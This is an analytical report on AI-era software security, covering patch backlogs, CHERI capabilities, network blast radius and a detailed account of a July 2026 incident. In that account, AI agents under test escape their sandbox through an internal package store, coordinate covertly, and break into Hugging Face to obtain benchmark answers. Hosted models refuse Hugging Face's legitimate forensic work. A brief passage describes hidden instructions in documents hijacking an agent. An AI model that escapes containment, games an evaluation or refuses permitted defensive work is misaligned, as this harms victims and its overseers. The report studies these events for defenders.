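Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws on Garrity's list by November. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) identifies them as an injection flaw in the publishing program Ghost and a flaw in Rejetto's file server that lets attackers forge login sessions. Memory-safe code would not have prevented either one. The low count suggests that few of the published findings have been useful to criminals so far. We can infer little from it about flaws that are still secret and unpatched, because they are not on the list.

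### Companies that fix their own code

Patching goes much faster when the company that finds a flaw also owns the code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with its new tool Claude Security, which used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the businesses fixing their own code, without going through volunteers and private disclosure. It did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so some of the difference may be because they were easier to fix.

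OpenAI mobilized more than 250 people to look for and fix flaws in its systems, treated the work as an emergency, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Its agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running copy of the software. After this step, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. The agents also wrote all the patches.

OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells the tools, and it published no total for the flaws it found or fixed. But it also reported a problem its tools had not solved. In follow-up checks, it found that some fixes engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running on all its machines, so even a company that writes and operates its own software can lose time between releasing a fix and installing it.

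Most findings may now come from Glasswing's partner companies. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in October that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 since April. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws were patched, so the open-source figures can't show how well the whole program is working.

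Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. A flaw caught before release doesn't add to the backlog, because nobody has to disclose it or install a patch for it.

### Translating C into Rust

Another way around the backlog is to replace old code instead of repairing it flaw by flaw. A good translation from C to Rust removes memory flaws that nobody has found yet. DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate such translation and to produce the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write.

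The main difficulty in translating C to Rust is that C code passes memory addresses without recording how long each block of memory is or which part of the program is responsible for freeing it. Rust requires both, so a translator has to work them out from how the program uses each address. If it just copies the addresses into Rust's "unsafe" blocks, the new program compiles but keeps the old flaws. Small standalone functions are the easiest to translate. A data structure shared by hundreds of functions is much harder, because they all have to change together.

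Developers usually test a translation by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Both versions of Norwell's file server should store "bill.pdf" the same way, but only the Rust version should refuse the twelve-character name. Someone has to decide which differences make the program safer and which are mistakes.

Tests can also miss rare mistakes. If a translation goes wrong on one input in 10 million, a million random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while an attacker can search for that input. A proof that the original and the translation behave the same on every permitted input would be much stronger evidence than testing. Many patches in DARPA's contest passed the available tests but still changed what the program did, and a translation changes far more code than a patch.

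Anthropic lists rewriting old code in memory-safe languages among the uses of Mythos Preview but gives no success rate. For now, such rewrites are more promising for small components than for entire operating systems. Maintainers would still have to review the new code, and customers would have to install it.

### When better search helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that better search tools help attackers at first and defenders later. Their model assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it, which the Glasswing figures show is a poor assumption for much open-source software. A small change to the model accounts for flaws that are known but not yet fixed.

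Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders find a share *d*. Of the flaws that defenders find, a share *f* is fixed in the copies people actually use. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws attackers can still use is:

*U* = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

Suppose both sides have equally good tools, so that *a* and *d* both equal *x*. The table shows how many of 100 flaws remain usable as the tools improve.

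| Share of flaws each side finds (*x*) | All fixed (*f* = 1) | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 14% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 | 47 |
| 75% | 19 | 30 | 47 | 67 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 | 86 |

When defenders fix everything they find, the number of usable flaws peaks at 25 and then falls to zero, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted. In general, the peak comes when *x* equals 1/(2*f*). If *f* is below one half, reaching the peak would require finding more than 100% of the flaws, so the number keeps rising as the tools improve. Defenders can therefore benefit from an equal improvement in both sides' tools only if they fix more than half of what they find.

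The 14% in the last column is the share of serious open-source flaws that maintainers had patched in May, and it is only a rough value for *f*. The true value could be lower, because the 14% leaves out flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet reported and counts patches that users have not installed. *f* will rise as maintainers work through the backlog. For a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and updates, *f* may be close to 1. The same AI model could therefore make Firefox safer while making a neglected open-source library more dangerous.

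Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently matters less when defenders finish few repairs. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers have 25 left when the searches are independent and none when both sides find the same 50. If defenders fix only 14% of the flaws they find, attackers have 47 left in the first case and 43 in the second.

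In the model, better scanning does not increase the number of fixed flaws if maintainers have time to fix only 14 of the 100, however many reports they receive. It raises *d* but lowers *f*. If attackers find 50 flaws, about 43 remain usable on average. If maintainers could tell which flaws attackers were likely to find and fixed those first, the number could fall to 36. Doubling the number of repairs to 28 without that guidance would give the same result. An AI service that rates flaws accurately, or one that writes patches maintainers can approve quickly, may therefore help an overloaded project more than another scanner would.

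## How far compartmentalization limits the damage of a breach

Some flaws will stay unpatched for months, so the damage from a breach depends partly on what an intruder can reach after exploiting one. Norwell lost its accounting database and its backups in an attack that began with a single overlong file name. Least privilege and compartmentalization can stop an intruder from getting that far, even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder will exploit first.

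### Access lists and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among eight principles for designing secure systems. A program with few permissions can do little harm, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake.

They also compared two ways of recording permissions. An access control list belongs to a resource and names everyone who may use it, such as the staff who may open Norwell's accounting database. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its holder to use it. Permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell shows what that program may do with that file. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023) explain in *CHERIoT* that an access control list keeps one column of this table with the file, while capabilities keep one row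 with the program.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two methods are fundamentally different, even though both record the same table. Hardy (1988) illustrates the practical difference in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there saved usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the system directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote it.

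The compiler was a deputy because it acted for the user with permissions of its own. The mistake was possible because the compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had named. A capability combines a file's name with the permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file. Ordinary operating systems can do something similar. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a design in which a separate program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler.

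Capabilities don't prevent every such mistake. If the compiler held capabilities for all the system files and chose among them by the name the user typed, it would still overwrite the bills.

In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep argues that AI agents will create many more confused deputies. Suppose an agent at Norwell reads customs papers and can also query the accounting database. An attacker could hide instructions in a customs paper, and the agent might carry them out with permissions the attacker lacks. If the agent could read only one paper at a time and had no access to the database, the attacker could do much less with the same instructions.

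### How CHERI works

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) builds capabilities into the processor. In an ordinary program, a pointer is a memory address, and faulty or hostile code can calculate any address. CHERI replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit capability that contains the address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. An additional bit, the validity tag, shows whether the capability is genuine, and programs can't write it directly.

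In the earlier example, Norwell's file server kept an uploaded file's name in boxes 1 to 8 of its memory, and boxes 9 to 12 recorded which instructions to run next. With CHERI, an attack on the server would go as follows:

1. The server's memory allocator holds a capability for a large area. It derives a smaller one for boxes 1 to 8 and gives that to the routine that copies names.
2. The attacker uploads a twelve-character name. When the routine tries to write to box 9, the processor finds that the box is out of bounds and stops the program before the write happens.
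3. If the attacker's code tries to widen the bounds, the processor refuses, because a program can only narrow a capability.
4. If the attacker overwrites a stored capability with other data, the processor clears its tag, and the program can no longer use it.

Bounds alone don't stop a use-after-free, so CHERI systems also use revocation. They hold freed memory in quarantine, search the rest of memory for capabilities that still point to it, and invalidate them before reusing the space.

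The same mechanism can divide a program into compartments, because code can reach only the memory that its capabilities lead to. The part of Norwell's file server that draws previews of uploaded pictures could have a capability for the picture but none for the server's passwords. The seL4 kernel separates programs from each other, but CHERI can draw boundaries inside one program, down to a single object.

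### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

Two groups of researchers have checked which past flaws CHERI would have blocked. Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) examined all the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) later separated the effect of bounds from that of revocation. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied flaws of every kind in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels.

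| Flaws | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's memory flaws from 2019 | About 43% | Almost 70% |
| 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
| 234 flaws in Linux device drivers | 38% | 70% |

Microsoft assumes in its figures that other protections are in place too. The lower figures apply to kernels today, because CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, doesn't yet have revocation in its kernel. Kernels allocate and free memory so often that Li and colleagues are unsure whether a practical revocation scheme is possible for them.

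Rust would have prevented an estimated 84% of the driver flaws, more than CHERI, but developers would first have had to rewrite the drivers. With CHERI, they can keep their C code and recompile it. Adapting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months, and a driver often needs only a couple of changed lines. But CHERI would have blocked none of the 36 kernel flaws that led to access-control violations. Even when CHERI blocks a flaw, the program may still crash, as it may with memory-safe languages.

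### What CHERI costs

Arm built an experimental processor called Morello with the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Arm delivered it in 2021 under a UK government program, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026). In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) ran 20 programs on it, including a database and a language model. The slowdown ranged from negligible to a factor of 1.65. Programs that use many pointers slowed the most, because Morello's pointers are twice the usual size and fill the processor's fast memory sooner. Part of the slowdown is specific to Morello, which reuses an older processor design with few changes. For example, its mechanism for predicting the next instructions doesn't track capability bounds.

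Developers still have to decide where the compartments should be. In *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023), researchers divided two popular applications on Morello and found that the work could take fairly little effort if they accepted less security and scalability. Badly chosen boundaries can fail, and *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) describes a malicious software library that got around the compartments and took a private key from the main program.

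CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, adapts CHERI to the tiny processors in devices such as sensors and smart locks. In a 2023 design, the added circuits more than doubled the size of a very small processor core. Ordinary memory protection, which is much coarser, also doubled it, and the CHERIoT core was only about 10% larger than the core with that protection. The core is also a small part of a whole chip. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen et al., 2025) reports a slowdown of about 21% on a standard test. Much of this comes from a narrow connection to memory that needs two reads to load one capability. A larger core in the 2023 tests slowed by less than 6%, even with two known compiler inefficiencies not yet fixed.

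The work needed to move existing software to CHERIoT depended less on the software's length than on what its designers had assumed about attackers. A network program of about 25,000 lines ran unmodified, but the researchers wrote another 1,700 lines to protect its connections with other compartments. A security program of 60,000 lines needed fewer than 10 changed lines and one annotation, because its designers had assumed that its callers might be hostile.

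### Apple's memory tags

CHERI is still mostly a research technology, but Apple already sells devices with a different hardware defense. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes this system, which the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. When a program allocates a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which stops most uses of old pointers.

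Unlike a CHERI capability, a memory tag doesn't record exact bounds or permissions. An attacker who learns or guesses the right tag can pass the check, so Apple put a lot of effort into keeping tags secret. With CHERI, knowing an address and its bounds isn't enough to make a valid capability. Apple also acknowledges that an overflow inside a single block can escape detection, although it considers exploitable cases extremely rare.

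Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks, at least six of them in full, and could not get any to work against the new system. But in May 2026 the security research team Calif announced that it had bypassed the same protection on a Mac. Its program started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control of the computer. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the attack, while human experts contributed the parts that defeated Apple's new defense. The team found the flaws on April 25 and had a working attack by May 1. Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

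The defense still has value after one successful attack, because the attack required suitable flaws, unusual expertise and an existing account on the machine. But Apple had spent five years on this system to make attacks much more expensive, and a small team with an AI model got past it in less than a week. Defenders should therefore plan for an intruder who takes full control of at least one machine.

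### Norwell's blast radius

Norwell can draw its network as a graph to find out how far such an intruder could go. Each machine is a point, and an arrow from one machine to another means an intruder who controls the first can take over the second. The blast radius is the number of other machines the intruder can reach by following the arrows.

Suppose Norwell has 207 machines: 200 staff laptops, two administrators' laptops and five servers. The servers are the file server, the accounting database, the backup server, a customs server that processes uploaded papers, and a login server that manages everyone's passwords. At first, every machine accepts the same administrator password and can connect to every other. An intruder who finds the password on the file server can reach any of the other 206 machines in one step.

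Norwell then gives each machine its own administrator password. This removes most of the arrows, but these remain:

- **File server** → backup server, customs server
- **Customs server** → accounting database
- **Backup server** → the other four servers, which it logs in to when making copies
- **Login server** → every machine
- **Administrators' laptops** → every machine

Starting at the file server, the intruder reaches the backup and customs servers in the first step, the database and the login server in the second, and all 202 laptops in the third, so the total is still 206.

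Norwell next removes two links. The backup server now fetches copies from the file server, which no longer has an account on the backup server. The database now collects invoices from the customs server, which can no longer log in to the database. The only arrow left from the file server leads to the customs server, which has no outgoing arrows.

| Change | Machines in reach of the file server | Steps to the database |
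|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 1 |
| Separate passwords only | 206 | 2 |
| Two links removed only | 206 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | No path |

Neither change alone reduces the number of machines at risk. A company that judged each change separately might therefore reject both, although together they protect 205 machines.

The count doesn't show that the intruder still gets every customs paper on the first two servers, or that they could add an arrow to the graph by finding a new flaw. The graph also weights all machines equally, though losing the database would hurt Norwell far more than losing a laptop.

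### More time and simpler responses

Suppose Norwell's administrators are away from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., an intruder enters at 6 p.m., and each step takes five hours. With the shared password, the intruder could compromise every machine by 11 p.m. With separate passwords, the intruder would reach the database at 4 a.m. but could not reach the staff laptops until 9 a.m., after the administrators had returned. The administrators could then protect the laptops without any automated defense if they noticed the intrusion quickly.

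This extra time shrinks as attackers get faster. If an AI agent needs 15 minutes per step, the same three steps take 45 minutes. Delaying it until 8 a.m. would take 56 steps, far more than a company like Norwell could arrange. Isolation that only slows an attacker is therefore becoming less valuable. Removing every known path to the database protects it at either speed, until the attacker finds a new one.

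Isolation also makes simple automated responses safer, such as the playbook that disconnects the file server when it contacts the database. If the alarm is false, customers can't upload papers until morning, but the rest of the company keeps working. Because a false alarm does little harm, Norwell has less need for an agent to investigate before the playbook runs.

CHERIoT offers a small example of an automatic response that needs no agent because it involves no choices. In a test, Amar and colleagues crashed a device's network compartment with a faulty message. The system restarted that compartment in 0.27 seconds while the others kept their state, and the application took another 12 seconds to reconnect. But an attacker who kept sending the message could make the compartment restart continually, and someone would then have to block the source or repair the flaw.

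### Exceptions, administrators and necessary connections

Permissions tend to accumulate because administrators forget to remove temporary ones. If a forgotten temporary exception gave the file server back its account on the backup server, the blast radius would rise from 1 to 206. If Norwell made 20 such exceptions a year and each had a 5% chance of reopening a path to the whole network, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 64%. An AI service with read-only access to the settings could redraw the graph every night and report any new path, and an administrator could decide which exceptions to remove.

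Administration systems are harder to isolate because they need broad access to do their job. If an intruder is equally likely to start at any of Norwell's 207 machines, the two changes reduce the average number of other machines the intruder can reach from 206 to about 4. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the backup server, the login server and the two administrators' laptops, because an intruder on any of these can still reach everything. Dividing machines into groups is therefore not enough if something connects the groups. An intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 likewise spread between clusters.

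An open-ended defensive agent with administrator rights everywhere would be a fifth such machine. Norwell could reduce this risk by giving separate, narrower services access to the laptops and to each server, but those services would then have to share information to follow an intruder from one machine to another.

Finally, the parts of a company have to exchange information. Norwell's staff, for example, must read the customs papers that customers upload. If an administrator opened an infected paper on the laptop used to manage the network, the intruder could again reach all 206 machines, even with separate passwords and both links removed. Administrators should use separate machines for managing the network and opening papers, and staff could open papers in a viewer with no access to anything else. Amar and colleagues recommend similar care inside a device, where each compartment has to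 check what it receives from the others. They found no way to rule out attacks through these permitted connections, but an intruder who has to get through several of them needs the defenders to make several mistakes instead of one.

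## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test of both strategies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers behind its website for sharing AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so this section examines the intrusion step by step, asking what could have prevented it and how well the defenders responded.

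### From a test to an intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. It had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

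The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. They used it as a message board and exploited unknown flaws in it to get out. The attack then went as follows:

- **July 8:** Agents reach the public internet.
- **July 9:** They take over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and use it as a base.
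- **July 10:** They find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset.
- **July 11:** A specially made dataset causes a Hugging Face server to disclose its own files, including passwords. About eleven and a half hours later, agents run their first commands on a server, and by midnight they fully control a production machine.
- **July 12:** They gain high-level access to several clusters (groups of connected machines) and copy private benchmark files.
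- **July 13:** They download private source code before Hugging Face cuts them off.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to the benchmarks, but they also took four of the company's own code repositories.

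Hugging Face described the intruder as a single agent, but a later review by the AI research organizations METR and Redwood Research found many more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

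### What could have stopped each stage

| Stage | Preventive control | Known and affordable? | Would memory safety have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving OpenAI's test environment | Remove every route to the internet, including routes through shared services | Known, but inconvenient for tests that need packages or web pages | No |
| Taking over the program at Modal | Require a login | Known and cheap | No |
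| Using leaked credentials | Search public files for credentials and cancel them | Known and fairly cheap | No |
| Entering Hugging Face | Isolate servers that open strangers' datasets, and keep passwords off them | Known, but needs engineering work | Only against a side route |
| Taking over a production machine | Block programs from the cloud service that issues machine credentials | Known and affordable | No |
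| Spreading between clusters | Apply least privilege to shared accounts, and store fewer secrets together | Known, and cheap for any one account | No |

On June 26, before the intrusion, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to become its administrators. OpenAI discovered this on July 5, took the compromised system offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. It restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8. Repairing known flaws, one kind of prevention, therefore gained OpenAI about a day. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment altogether, which also protects against flaws in Artifactory that nobody has found.

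The agents got into Hugging Face through a service that processed datasets from anyone. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that a safety rule checked which remote addresses a dataset could point to, but not whether it pointed to files on the server itself. The agents later used an injection flaw to run commands hidden in a dataset's settings. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* criticizes Hugging Face for running this service without a sandbox.

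A memory-safety flaw played a small part in the intrusion. One agent made a server read past the end of a block of memory and return some of the neighboring data, which a memory-safe language would have prevented. But other agents had already stolen passwords, and about an hour later they were running commands through the injection flaw. If Hugging Face had rewritten the whole service in Rust with the same design, the main attack would still have worked.

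Excessive permissions then turned a break-in on one server into a much larger problem. According to noze, a shared account had full administrator rights over several clusters because of a setup mistake. Kaspersky adds that one stored record held 136 keys. An AI service that listed every account with such rights each week could have alerted someone to the mistake. Hugging Face blocked access to the credential-issuing service across the cluster only after the attack, which suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle.

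Permissions limited the intrusion where they were narrow. A GPT-5.6 agent that took over one server obtained temporary credentials for that machine, but the system denied its attempt to read the cluster's stored secrets.

Most of the agents' attempts failed, but Kaspersky suggests that an AI agent could try 500 routes where a person might try five. If each route has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works rises from about 5% with five routes to more than 99% with 500. Companies have often postponed fixing weaknesses that seemed unlikely to be exploited, and such persistence makes the delay much riskier.

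### Alarms that did not bring anyone

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with revealing the attack by connecting signals from different sources. But *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a TryHackMe training exercise based on the incident, explains that the system didn't raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. Kaspersky notes that Hugging Face's defenses had also blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting.

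The break-in began on a Saturday. If an alert had reached someone that morning, they would have had most of the day to cancel the stolen passwords and shut down the dataset service before the agents ran any commands. Even after the first command, the agents took several more hours to gain high-level access to multiple clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

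People then contained the intrusion by cutting off the agents' network access, closing the flaws used for entry, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reports that they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code that responders could not tell from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

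OpenAI's response failed differently. People saw the evidence and misjudged it, so faster machines would not have helped. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On July 5, a second alert led responders to the administrator-level compromise, and OpenAI restarted testing two days later. OpenAI had received both warnings in the two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

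Under a playbook OpenAI has adopted since the intrusion, responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on a playbook that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what the attack looked like.

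### Reconstructing the attack

After containment, Hugging Face had to work out which systems the agents had touched and which credentials they had stolen. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the log and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. An expert panel in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* gives a more cautious figure of about a day instead of three or four.

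The analysis was also more complete than a simple search. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a basic scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets. Decoding the traffic recovered four times as many. The difference matters because defenders can't selectively replace a stolen password if they don't know it was stolen.

Hugging Face first tried hosted models from commercial providers, including Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. The company had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell whether it was investigating an attack or preparing one. OpenAI, by contrast, had deliberately reduced such refusals in the models behind the attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It now advises defenders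 to choose and test such a model before they need it.

By the definitions used here, the log-analysis tools that Hugging Face calls agents were AI services. They turned a finished log into a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, a task that did not require permission to change the live network.

### Nine days without a name

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know who was behind it or which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to another ExploitGym run. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used.

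Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Together with the matching credentials, the server name was strong evidence, though on its own it could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The companies made the connection nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21.

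Hugging Face could cut off access without knowing who the attacker was, but earlier identification could have stopped the agents at their source. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym on July 19, when agents broke out of a container (an isolated software environment) on OpenAI's network using a publicly known Linux flaw that already had an available exploit. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it learned the source, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent".

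### How each side reads the case

Advocates of prevention can point to Hugging Face's own conclusions. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the link collector skybrian quotes the company, which calls the individual weaknesses "familiar" and lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed machine credentials, overly broad access and long-lived passwords. Joshua Wright, a member of the SANS panel, likewise found no new techniques in the attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) goes further in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concluding that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists, so the whole industry has to write more secure software.

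Advocates of response reply that every company has familiar weaknesses and can't know in advance which ones an attacker will combine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that basic security measures alone can't stop autonomous agents. Gadi Evron, an adviser to the industry group that wrote it, says in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* that he expects attackers always to find some neglected weakness. He wants defenders to have AI models that are good at hacking. Lee recommends honeypots, including fake credentials, because agents have trouble telling them from the real thing.

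The advocates of prevention better explain how the intrusion grew. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents relied heavily on permissions and credentials that the company could have restricted. The strongest evidence for response is OpenAI's failed repair of Artifactory. A well-funded company fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another within a day. But that failure also supports stronger isolation, so it doesn't clearly favor response over prevention.

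OpenAI says its agents attacked "hardened production environments", but this is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses Hugging Face listed. The case therefore provides little evidence of how a well-isolated system would have fared against the same agents. It also became known because the attack succeeded. Companies that stop an attack at the first step have less to report, and many may never learn that an AI agent was behind it.

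The evidence comes mostly from the two companies involved. METR and Redwood provided an outside check, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes both warnings OpenAI had received earlier. OpenAI's account of those warnings embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable, but outsiders have less basis for judging whether it is complete.

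The response might have looked worse against a deliberate attacker. Nobody had told the agents to avoid detection, so they repeated themselves and left thousands of traces. The SANS panel advises companies to rehearse against a stealthier version of the attack. The agents also did limited damage because they were looking for test answers. A ransomware gang with the same access could have started encrypting Hugging Face's systems early on Sunday, more than a day before the company cut the agents off.

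## How fast a response must be and how much autonomy that requires

Hugging Face had hours to react to its first alarms, but the alarms didn't page anyone. Many intruders leave defenders much less time. If people can't respond quickly enough, some of the response has to be automatic, but that part may not need much autonomy.

### The timing condition

Containment works if the defenders finish before the intruder reaches the goal:

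*D* + *C* + *A* < *G*

*D* is the time from entry to detection, *C* the time to choose a response, *A* the time to carry it out, and *G* the attacker's time from entry to the goal.

Suppose Norwell puts one administrator on call at night, and a monitoring program detects an intruder on the file server after 20 seconds. The administrator needs 25 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert, then two minutes to disconnect the server. A playbook takes one second to check its condition and ten to disconnect the server. An adaptive agent can disconnect it just as fast, but first spends 90 seconds reading logs.

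| Responder | Total time | Goal reached in 30 minutes | Goal reached in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call administrator | 27 min 20 s | In time, by less than 3 minutes | Too late |
| Playbook | 31 s | In time | In time, by 29 seconds |
| Adaptive agent | 2 min | In time | Too late |

Only the playbook stops the one-minute attack. A faster agent might also stop it, but investigating will usually make an agent slower than a fixed rule. The need for a very fast response is therefore a reason to choose simpler automation rather than more autonomy.

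Even the playbook depends on quick detection. If the monitoring program took 50 seconds to detect the intruder, the total would be 61 seconds and the playbook would fail too. Norwell can also gain time by isolating its machines from each other, which raises *G*.

### How fast attackers move

In many intrusions, detection takes far longer than everything else. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Replacing a 25-minute human decision with an instant one would shorten a 14-day intrusion by about 0.1%. Some spies hide in routers and other network devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software. One of their tools, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases, while companies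 typically keep logs for only 90 days.

Criminals who want quick money move much faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's entry and the first move to another machine. For criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Norwell's on-call administrator would respond less than two minutes before the average breakout, and too late for many of the faster ones.

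Criminal groups often specialize, with one group breaking into a network and passing its access to another that deploys ransomware. According to Mandiant, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group still has to explore the network, gain privileges and find the backups before it can do damage. In 2022, staff who removed a routine piece of malware within a few hours often did so before the more dangerous group got access. Defenders no longer have that time, and Kutscher now advises treating such alerts as urgent. Access from an earlier compromise began 30% of the ransomware cases in 2025, twice the share in 2024.

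Mandiant also estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to about minus seven days, so attackers start, on average, about a week before a patch exists. A few zero-days exploited long before they were patched could pull this mean down. A fully patched network can therefore still need a response, though the estimate doesn't measure how fast an intrusion moves.

AI will probably reduce *G* further. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite data from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, in which the fastest quarter of attacks stole data four times as fast in 2025 as a year earlier. But an AI attacker isn't fast at every stage. At Hugging Face, the agents took more than eleven hours to go from stealing their first passwords to running their first command on a server.

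### Experiments with automated defenders

Researchers mostly train and test automated defenders in simulators, because an agent learning by trial and error could do too much damage on a live network. *COHORT* (2026) sorts these defenders by how they choose their actions. Scripted defenders follow a fixed sequence of actions, such as a playbook. Planning defenders work out a sequence from a model of the network. Defenders trained by reinforcement learning learn through practice which actions score highest, and defenders built on language models draw on general knowledge.

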